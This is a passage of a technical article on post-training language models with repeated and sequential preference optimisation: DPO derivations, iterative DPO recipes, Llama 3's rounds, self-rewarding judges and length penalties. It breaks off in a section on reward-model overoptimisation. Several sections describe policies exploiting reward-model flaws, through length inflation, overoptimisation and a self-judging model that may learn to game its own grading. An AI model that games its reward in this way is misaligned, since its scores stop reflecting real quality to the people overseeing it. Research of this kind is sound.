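# Sequential and repeated preference optimisation in language model post-training

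## Preference stages, rounds and schedules

A pretrained language model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training loosely refers to everything developers do next to make it one. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or other models write good responses to a set of prompts and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. Preference training follows, using comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that comparisons are more practical than scores because raters often struggle to score a single answer accurately and find it easier to pick the better of two.

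Many developers run preference training more than once. They repeat one method on fresh data, run two methods in sequence, or alternate between them. The schedule is the plan for when each method runs and how often.

Most such plans derive from InstructGPT, OpenAI's adaptation of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built in three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labellers. They then collected the labellers' rankings of model outputs and used them to train a reward model, which scores any response by predicting the labellers' preference. Finally, they optimised the language model against that score with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They wrote that the second and third steps "can be iterated continuously" on comparisons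 from the current best model, although most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Learning from pairs requires some assumption about how people produce them, and the usual one is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a labeller picks the first over the second with probability

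$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two rewards counts. A gap of zero makes the choice a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, a fact on which the derivation of DPO turns.

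The model simplifies preferences by giving each response a single number, which cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The labels are also noisy. The labellers Ouyang and colleagues used for training agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of those labellers' choices predicted the others' choices with about 70% accuracy.

### The objective and its two terms

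Preference training in its standard form looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy produces. The second penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging each one's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference.

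*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from such text can get high scores for poor answers (overoptimisation). Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse to a handful of high-reward responses.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says the penalty is disappearing from recent recipes for models that use tools over many turns. He cites GLM-5, which removes it, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, which train with no reference policy. One reason he gives is that a verifiable reward, such as a passed unit test, is much less prone to overoptimisation than a learned score. The objective above remains the natural starting point for stages that rely on learned preferences.

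The older method has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$ by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$ over the pairs, which is the Bradley-Terry formula written as a classification loss. Then they run reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, the KL penalty is subtracted from each score, and PPO or a related algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Dong and colleagues point out that PPO loads several large models at once (the policy, a value network, the reward model and the reference) and needs a lot of tuning to perform at its best.

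### From the objective to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. It rests on the fact that the objective has an exact solution. Write out the KL term and gather everything under one expectation, and for each prompt the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where

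$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The formula has a plain reading: take each response's probability under the reference, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale. A large $\beta$ barely tilts the reference, while a small one piles probability onto the responses with the highest reward.

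The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask which parameters make the observed choices most likely, and the DPO loss appears:

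$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

It is the reward-model loss again, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ standing where the reward used to be.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In this invented example, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −60 to the chosen response and −58 to the rejected one, so it slightly favours the latter. $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows this pair at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical, and under two possible later policies.

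| | At the start | Later policy A | Later policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −60 | −58 | −62 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −58 | −66 | −70 |
| Change for the chosen response | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Change for the rejected response | 0 | −8 | −12 |
| Margin (first change minus second) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Margin times β | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss, −log σ(margin times β) | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

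At the start the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, as it is for every pair. Both later policies cut the loss to 0.313, although policy A has made the good answer about seven times more likely and policy B has made it about seven times less likely. The losses are equal because the loss depends only on how far the bad answer has fallen behind the good one since the start. Under policy B, both answers have become less likely. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, describes this as one of the core problems of DPO but says its exact impact is not well known. The lost probability moves to other answers, and the loss does not control which ones.

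Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{margin})$, which for the same numbers is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 for the later policies. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the margin of 10 would already have cut the weight to 0.007, and the pair would barely move the policy. A higher $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference without an explicit penalty during training.

In theory, DPO and training with a reward model lead to the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out when this holds in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. With unlimited data, both methods reach equally good policies if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. If the policy model can't, the reward-model method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it can still find the best policy the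 model can represent. If instead the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO has the advantage. InstructGPT may have been such a case, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of up to 175 billion.

When data is limited, DPO can have a larger error than a separately trained reward model. In a task that Shi and colleagues constructed, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while the error of a reward model that exploits the sparsity falls to roughly $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the numerators are 10,000 and about 92, ignoring constants. It is unknown how closely human preferences resemble this task, so the result is better evidence of how a gap can arise than of how large it is in practice.

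### What the labels "DPO" and "RLHF" leave open

Descriptions of post-training often identify a stage only as "DPO" or "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which is less informative than it seems. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that the stage called RLHF does not always involve humans or reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues reserve the term for methods that use a reward model, while Dong and colleagues use it in the title of a recipe that trains with the DPO loss on labels from a model. Comparing two schedules requires knowing where the preference signal came from, how recently the responses were generated, and which loss updated the policy.

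The signal can come from people, from a reward model or another model acting as judge, or from a check such as whether the final answer is correct.

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from an older or different model. Offline training uses responses collected once, before the run. Online training samples new responses at every step, and semi-online training refreshes them at intervals. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe all three using $s$, the number of parameter updates between successive copies of the trained weights to the response generator. Offline training has $s=\infty$, online training has $s=1$, and their semi-online runs used values from 5 to 100.

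An offline dataset can start out on-policy. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, the pairs come from the reference model, which is also the starting policy, so the data are on-policy at the first update and become less so with each later update. The drift can be large. Dong and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic's early work on Claude in which the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial policy exceeded $e^{25}$.

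The loss may be that of PPO, DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or plain supervised fine-tuning on the best of several samples. GRPO scores a group of responses to one prompt and rewards each according to its score relative to the group's average. Losses differ in whether they actively lower the probability of bad responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) calls this the negative gradient and distinguishes it from on-policy sampling.

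Well-known recipes combine the three choices freely. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes one of them, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples several responses and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward-model score.

| Recipe | Preference signal | Freshness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Reward model fitted to human rankings | Online | PPO |
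| Original DPO outline, Rafailov and colleagues | Human labels | Offline | DPO |
| Iterative DPO, Dong and colleagues | Proxy model fitted to open datasets | Refreshed each round | DPO |
| Maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues | Automatic answer checker | Offline, semi-online and online | DPO; GRPO online only |
| Rejection sampling, *Llama 2* | Reward model | Refreshed between rounds | Supervised |

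Separating the choices matters because their effects differ in size. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with the same reward model throughout. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is the share of comparisons a model wins after an adjustment for judges' preference for long answers. With GPT-4 as judge, the starting model scored 27.3%, offline DPO 53.2%, semi-online DPO with $s=10$ 81.6%, online DPO 83.1% and online GRPO 75.2%. Fresher responses therefore added about 30 points under the DPO loss, while the choice between DPO and GRPO made a difference of about 8 points when both were online. The gap between losses is less dependable, because GRPO led online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, whereas offline DPO came last of the trained models on both benchmarks with both judges. These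 results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

The better-known comparison of PPO with DPO is harder to interpret. Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same preference data and found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their evaluations. But their PPO sampled responses online, while their DPO trained on a static dataset. Because the methods differed in both loss and sampling, the 0.7 points cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

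*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data help most in tasks with objective answers, such as maths and coding, while off-policy data help most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It also finds that a balanced mixture works better than either alone.

Dividing methods into those that train with a reward model and those that train without one is often misleading. DPO needs no reward model in its loss, but a person or a model has to label the new responses in each round, and human labels are expensive. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a preference model on public datasets to do the labelling. Lanchantin and colleagues used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each open-ended prompt as the chosen and rejected pair. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO rounds in which a reward model selects responses for the supervised step.

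These recipes differ from PPO in how they use the reward model's score. PPO and GRPO use the size of the score, while DPO uses it only to decide which response counts as better, so a narrow win trains the policy in the same way as a large one. A reward model that scores long or flattering answers too highly can pass that bias to the policy under either method, so a reader who sees a claim that a schedule "needs no reward model" should check how the preference pairs were labelled.

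### Stages, rounds and schedules

A stage is one training run with one method and one objective, starting from the previous run's checkpoint. A round consists of sampling responses, labelling them and training on them. An epoch is one pass through data already collected. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised model for 16 epochs on the same demonstrations, which counts as one stage.

A stage can contain more than one round. A semi-online run of 1,500 updates with $s=10$ refreshes its responses 150 times, so it has 150 small rounds in one stage. In iterative DPO, each round normally covers a whole dataset and is its own stage. Two teams that both report three rounds may therefore have used very different amounts of fresh data, and the count means little without the number of prompts and updates in each round.

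Write D for a DPO stage and R for a reward-model-based stage, meaning reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores. The main schedules, all starting from an SFT model, then look like this:

| Schedule | Diagram | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | D-D-D or R-R-R | Several rounds of one method, each with new responses |
| Sequential | D-R or R-D | Different methods, once each, in a fixed order |
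| Alternating | D-R-D-R | Two methods in turn, returning to the first after the second |

Three passes of DPO over one fixed dataset are three epochs of a single D stage, not a repeated schedule. R-R-R is ambiguous in another way, because the same reward model may be used throughout or a new one may be trained on new comparisons before each stage, as proposed in the InstructGPT recipe.

Published schedules do not always fit one category. *Llama 2* reports that Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version of the chat model, then combined it "sequentially" with PPO, applying PPO to the rejection-sampling checkpoint "before sampling again". This wording suggests that Meta then returned to rejection sampling, which would make the later part of the schedule alternating, even though the paper calls it sequential.

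A diagram also omits the reference policy, which can mislead readers. Some teams keep the original SFT model as the reference for every stage. Others replace it with the latest checkpoint, so the KL penalty starts each stage at zero. Suppose every stage reaches its optimum and the reward never changes. A second stage then leaves the policy unchanged if the reference is fixed. If the reference is updated, the formula for the optimum implies that each stage multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so three stages produce the same policy as a single stage with a third of the $\beta$. Real stages stop short of the optimum and new labels alter the reward, so the equivalence is only approximate. Still, some of the apparent benefit of repetition may come from a looser penalty, and a fair test of D-D-D against a single D would tune $\beta$ for the single stage as well.

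## Running repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation

Repeated DPO, which most papers call iterative DPO, runs the offline method in a loop. In each round, developers choose prompts, sample responses from the current model, score them, turn the scores into preference pairs and train on the pairs with the DPO loss. The new model then generates the responses for the next round. *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version in which the policy generates two responses to each prompt and a reward model picks the winner. Other recipes use the same loop but differ in how the steps are carried out.

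### The steps of a round and the options at each

A developer must first decide whether each round gets new prompts. Dong and colleagues drew 60,000 prompts from six public collections and used a different 20,000 in each of three rounds. Chen and colleagues kept the same 48,000 prompts throughout, which let them track how the reward on each one changed. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2024) started with only 3,200 human-written instructions, so they used Llama 2-Chat 70B to write more in the same style. The prompts should not overlap with the test set, because training on test questions for several rounds would inflate the result. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) removed prompts that also appear in AlpacaEval 2.0.

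Next, the current model generates responses. Two per prompt are enough to make a pair, but more give a wider choice. Yuan and colleagues sampled four. Dong and colleagues give the number as eight in one place and 16 in another, with half sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a higher temperature makes sampling more random). They do this to encourage exploration, because the policy learns only from the kinds of response that appear in its pairs and learns little from two near-identical samples.

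Sampling also takes the most time. With responses of up to 512 tokens, Chen and colleagues spent 71.8% of their run time on generation, 28.1% on training and 0.1% on scoring. Reusing a random half of the old responses made the model significantly worse at following instructions. They had more success when they generated new responses only for the prompts whose current responses had the lowest rewards. In one round, the lower-scoring half of the prompts had accounted for 68.6% of the total gain in reward. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since a prompt with an unlucky sample tends to get a higher reward next time even if the model hasn't improved. Still, when GPT-4 judged the models on 300 test prompts, generating new responses for the lowest-scoring 70% of prompts gave results comparable to doing so for all of them, while choosing a random 70% did worse. Overall, the method made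 training 1.27 to 1.56 times faster.

Any of the preference signals described earlier can supply the scores. A reward model can rate each response separately or compare two at a time. Dong and colleagues trained both kinds, and the pairwise model scored 94.7% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 86.4% for the separate scorer. They still used the separate scorer, which needs only one call per response and lets a developer who wants shorter answers subtract a length penalty from its score.

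The usual way to form a pair is to choose the highest-scoring response and reject the lowest-scoring one, dropping the prompt if the two tie. This gives the clearest label but the easiest contrast. To make the contrast harder, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, rejected the best response that scored below the winner by at least a set margin. The rejected response matters, because when Yuan and colleagues added high-scoring responses to the training data without rejected ones, the model did not improve.

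Chen and colleagues also made large wins count for more than narrow ones by multiplying each pair's loss by $\sigma(\beta_2(r_w-r_l))$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward-model scores of the winning and losing responses. A near-tie then gets about half the weight of an overwhelming win.

The developer chooses which checkpoint to start each round of training from. Dong and colleagues' theoretical recipe restarts from the SFT model in every round and trains on all the pairs collected so far. In practice, they continued from the previous round's model, which halved the training time without a visible loss of performance.

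Finally, the developer either keeps the reference policy or resets it. Dong et al. kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, which guards against slow drift. Liu et al., Chen et al. and He et al. reset the reference to the previous round's model, which gives later rounds more room to improve but loosens the overall penalty.

The last round may not produce the best model, so Dong and colleagues' recipe returns the policy from whichever round does best on a validation set. Yuan and colleagues also evaluated the model within rounds, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps and using Claude 2 to compare its answers with those of the previous checkpoint.

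### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a larger loop, in which each round includes reward modelling and supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO. Meta ran six rounds. The table shows what changed between rounds.

| Part of the round | What Meta renewed |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Harder ones as the model improved, aimed at its weak areas |
| Human comparisons | New ones, each between responses from two different models |
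| Reward model | Trained on all the comparisons available so far |
| Supervised data | The reward model's pick from 10 to 30 new samples per prompt, plus new synthetic data |
| DPO data | Mainly the latest batches of comparisons |

Annotators graded each preference on a four-point scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta trained only on preferences with the top two grades. Annotators could also edit the preferred response, which gave the reward model a third response ranked above the other two.

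Meta trained the reward model on a longer history of preference data than it used for DPO. It gave DPO the latest batches because they are closer to what the current policy writes. The age of the data matters less for a reward model, which can learn from a comparison no matter which model wrote the responses. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the particular responses in its pairs, and responses from an old model may contain mistakes that the current one no longer makes.

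According to the paper, the supervised step starts from the pretrained model, so Meta's final weights appear to have gone through one supervised stage and one DPO stage, rather than six DPO stages in sequence. On this reading, the earlier rounds served to improve the data for both stages. A better model generated better responses, which were then used to train a fresh copy of the pretrained model in the next round. This schedule differs from D-D-D, although both count as repeated DPO.

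Restarting training each round prevents weight changes from accumulating, but the data can still reintroduce unwanted patterns. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its training data, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them.

Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. It excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, because they occur in both responses and the loss would try to raise and lower their probability at the same time. Leaving them in sometimes made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta also added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This counters the problem with policy B in the earlier table, where the loss fell although the good answer had become less likely. Meta also tried PPO, and reports that DPO needed less compute at this scale and performed better,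 especially at following precise instructions.

Meta found that training its 405-billion-parameter model on its own coding answers did not help and sometimes made it worse. It then ran the generated code through automatic checks and unit tests, sent failures back to the model for repair, and kept only the dialogues that passed. The model corrected about 20% of the solutions in this way. These checks allowed Meta to run several rounds, with each improved model producing better training data for the next.

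### An open recipe and its results

Meta did not release the data it used in its six rounds. Dong and colleagues aimed to publish a recipe that others could reproduce. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and did their own supervised fine-tuning on public data.

The reward model learned from about 850,000 pairs in ten public datasets. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labelled around two thirds of these, so much of the recipe's "human feedback" came from OpenAI's models. In each of the three rounds, the policy generated several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs for two epochs with $\beta=0.1$.

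The paper plots performance by round, but its tables list results for only the final models and two baselines. The win rates below are percentages, and the lengths are averages on Arena-Hard.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 5.6 | – |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | – |
| Three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
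| Three rounds with another reward model | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

Three rounds of DPO beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. But the iterative model also used different prompts, different labels and more training than the offline model, which trained for one epoch on Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses. The comparison therefore shows that the whole recipe worked better, but not how much the second and third rounds contributed.

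The last row of the table shows the results when Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, a public one with a stronger preference for long responses. After three rounds, the model scored below offline DPO on AlpacaEval and only slightly above it on Arena-Hard, so repetition did not make up for a weaker reward model. The training loss was lower with UltraRM-13B, so it would not have revealed the problem. Dong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM-13B's labels were more consistent and therefore easier to learn.

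The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character, so a response 1,000 characters longer than another needs one extra point of reward to rank equally. The penalty raised the AlpacaEval score by 6.8 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7. The lower Arena-Hard score may not mean the shorter answers were worse, because this version of Arena-Hard, unlike AlpacaEval, does not adjust for length.

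Two further results suggest caution about small differences on these benchmarks. Changing the GPT-4 judge's configuration raised the same model's AlpacaEval score from 31.3% to 37.2%. Other training settings raised the score to 44.8% but significantly lowered performance on academic benchmarks. The researchers chose to present the lower-scoring model after having people read its answers to randomly chosen prompts.

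### Length growth and the penalised loss

Dong and colleagues saw responses grow longer over their rounds, and Liu and colleagues studied this problem. They started from openchat-3.5-0106, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and used a reward model with 34 billion. In the first round, they trained on the top two existing responses to each prompt in Nectar. In the second and third, the current policy wrote the responses and the reward model labelled them.

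With the ordinary DPO loss, the average answer on AlpacaEval reached a length of 5,600 by the third round, nearly three times GPT-4's 2,000. The paper gives no unit, but AlpacaEval reports length in characters, so the figure is almost certainly characters and not tokens. The long answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. GPT-4 as judge still preferred them to the baseline's answers 57.6% of the time, or 45.5% after adjustment for length. (The text of the paper gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, which seems to be the gap between these two figures.)

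Repeated rounds make length bias worse than a single round does. If the reward model slightly favours long answers, the chosen responses are longer on average, and the policy learns to write longer ones. In the next round, both responses to each prompt are longer, and the reward model again favours the longer of the two.

The remedy adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

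Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin, measured against the previous round's model, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues used $\alpha=0.02$ and applied the penalty only from the second round onwards, because the first round had brought answers close to the length they wanted.

The length term changes how strongly each pair affects the policy, but not which response is labelled the winner. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term is +2, and the weight on the pair's gradient at the start of the round is 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −2 and the weight is 0.88. A pair won by the shorter response therefore gets about seven times the weight of an otherwise equal pair won by the longer one. Dong and colleagues apply their penalty earlier, to the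 scores, where it can reverse the label.

These are the results with the penalised loss. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 | 72.0 |
| Round 1 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 2,058 | 73.7 |
| Round 2 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 1,938 | 66.4 |
| Round 3 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 | 65.8 |

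The win rate on AlpacaEval rose in every round. Responses grew about 50% longer in the first round, which had no length penalty, and then stayed at almost the same length. After the third round, the model was about even with the baseline, GPT-4 Preview, but the judge was also a GPT-4 model. Results on other tests were weaker. On Arena-Hard, a single round of DPO scored 22.1%, ahead of three rounds with the penalty (20.7%) and without it (18.1%). The mathematics score fell by almost eight points between the first round and the third. The title's claim of a 7B model at "GPT-4 level" therefore holds on AlpacaEval but not in general.

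### Extra epochs against new rounds

A new round takes more work than another pass over the old pairs, but extra passes may not be an adequate substitute. Liu and colleagues continued training on the first round's data and found no significant gain after the first epoch, whereas two rounds with fresh responses added 21 points to the length-controlled win rate.

The DPO loss suggests why further epochs on the same preference pairs add little. Once the policy has learned to separate the two responses in a pair, that pair's gradient shrinks. The responses also become less relevant as the policy changes. New samples show the policy's current behaviour, including any faults that training has just introduced.

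However, the experiment does not fully separate the effect of fresh data from other differences. Other models generated the first dataset and the policy generated the later ones, so part of the gain may come from switching to on-policy data rather than from refreshing it. A fairer test would compare three rounds of training on new samples with three epochs of training on responses sampled once from the starting model. Resetting the reference policy is another difference, because it let the repeated schedule move further from the starting model.

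In this setting, more passes over old pairs could not replace new ones. This does not mean that one epoch is always best, and Dong and colleagues used two in each round.

### When the model judges its own responses

A fixed reward model is a limitation in a long loop because it stays the same while the policy changes. Yuan and colleagues tried to remove this limitation by making the policy its own judge. The same Llama 2 70B model writes the responses and then grades them using a different prompt, so improving the model may also improve the grading.

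The researchers began with supervised training on the 3,200 instructions with good responses and on 1,630 examples of judging, each with a written justification and a score out of five. They kept the judging examples only if the scores matched human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and graded each response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed the pair for DPO. The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The paper counts the supervised stage as the first of its "three iterations", so its results cover two rounds of DPO.

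The raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% after supervised training to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers also found improvement in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts.

The model's judging also improved. Before training on judging examples, it agreed with human preferences on 65.1% of pairs. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two DPO rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improved because it is itself a form of instruction following. Most of the gain, though, came from the judging examples, which had been checked against human rankings. The three points gained during DPO are a small change on a test set of 541 examples. The wording of the grading prompt had a much larger effect. With a different five-point scale, agreement before training on judging examples was only 26.6%.

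The same arrangement can let the judge drift, because a model that favours a certain style rewards it, trains on it and carries that bias into the next round, with no outside score to correct it. There are signs that this may have begun. Average response length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552, and the win rates above are not adjusted for length. In the second DPO round, the responses the model gave full marks were slightly less likely to be the ones people ranked highest (43.2%, down from 44.3%). Scores on GSM8K and three other knowledge and reasoning tests fell over the two rounds, while MMLU scores held steady. Yuan and colleagues say the improvement probably saturates in realistic settings, and leave open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading.

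*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version of the loop that makes the danger easy to see. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy $\pi_t$, and the reference resets to $\pi_t$ in each round. Training pushes the new policy towards

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{\pi_t(y')}=\log\pi_t(y)-\log\pi_t(y')$$

If training reaches this target exactly, each round squares the odds between any two responses. If a model starts by giving one of two answers a probability of 60%, that probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the model already leans towards the better answer, but it strengthens a preference for the worse answer just as quickly. The judge that Yuan and colleagues trained is less circular because it reasons about a response before scoring it, so its scores don't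 have to favour what the model was most likely to write.

Later work has mostly tried to make the judge more reliable. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, where a fluent solution can hide one wrong step. The paper instead has the model judge individual reasoning steps rather than whole answers. It also describes related work in which the model evaluates its own judgements. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used some external supervision in its experiments. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored pairs of responses to produce judging examples, and the researchers kept an example only if the chosen response scored higher.

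He and colleagues run two DPO rounds to train a model that explains features, which are patterns in the internal activity of another language model. To test an explanation, they have a separate model write texts that fit it and measure how strongly those texts activate the feature, so they don't need a learned judge of quality. A plausible explanation whose texts fail to activate the feature becomes a useful rejected response. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first DPO round raised the share of generated texts that triggered the right feature by 26%, and the second brought a further improvement. The test still depends on the model that writes the texts, and few tasks outside this narrow one can be measured so directly.

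## Running repeated rounds of reward modelling and reinforcement learning

Few tasks allow a direct test of quality, so developers usually rely on a learned reward model when they apply reinforcement learning to open-ended requests. In the repeated schedule (R-R-R in the earlier notation), they collect comparisons between responses from the latest policy and train a new reward model before each run of reinforcement learning.

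### Why one reward model is not enough

A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If the longer answer was always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

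Scores also contain noise, even on familiar text. Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses, and some of those score highly by luck. Suppose that a score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is then the gain in score multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in the reward model's scores has the same variance as true quality, half of any gain in score is real. This kind of noise slows improvement but never reverses it, so Gao and colleagues attribute falls in quality mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

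Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic observed the problem with human data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then ran reinforcement learning against one and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. The true error may have been larger than this gap, because two reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

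### The scaling law for overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is the point at which the reward-model score keeps rising but true quality does not. Finding this point with human judges would take many labels, so Gao and colleagues simulated the judges. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. Finally, they ran PPO against a proxy and scored the resulting policy with the gold model.

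They measured the distance the policy had moved as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

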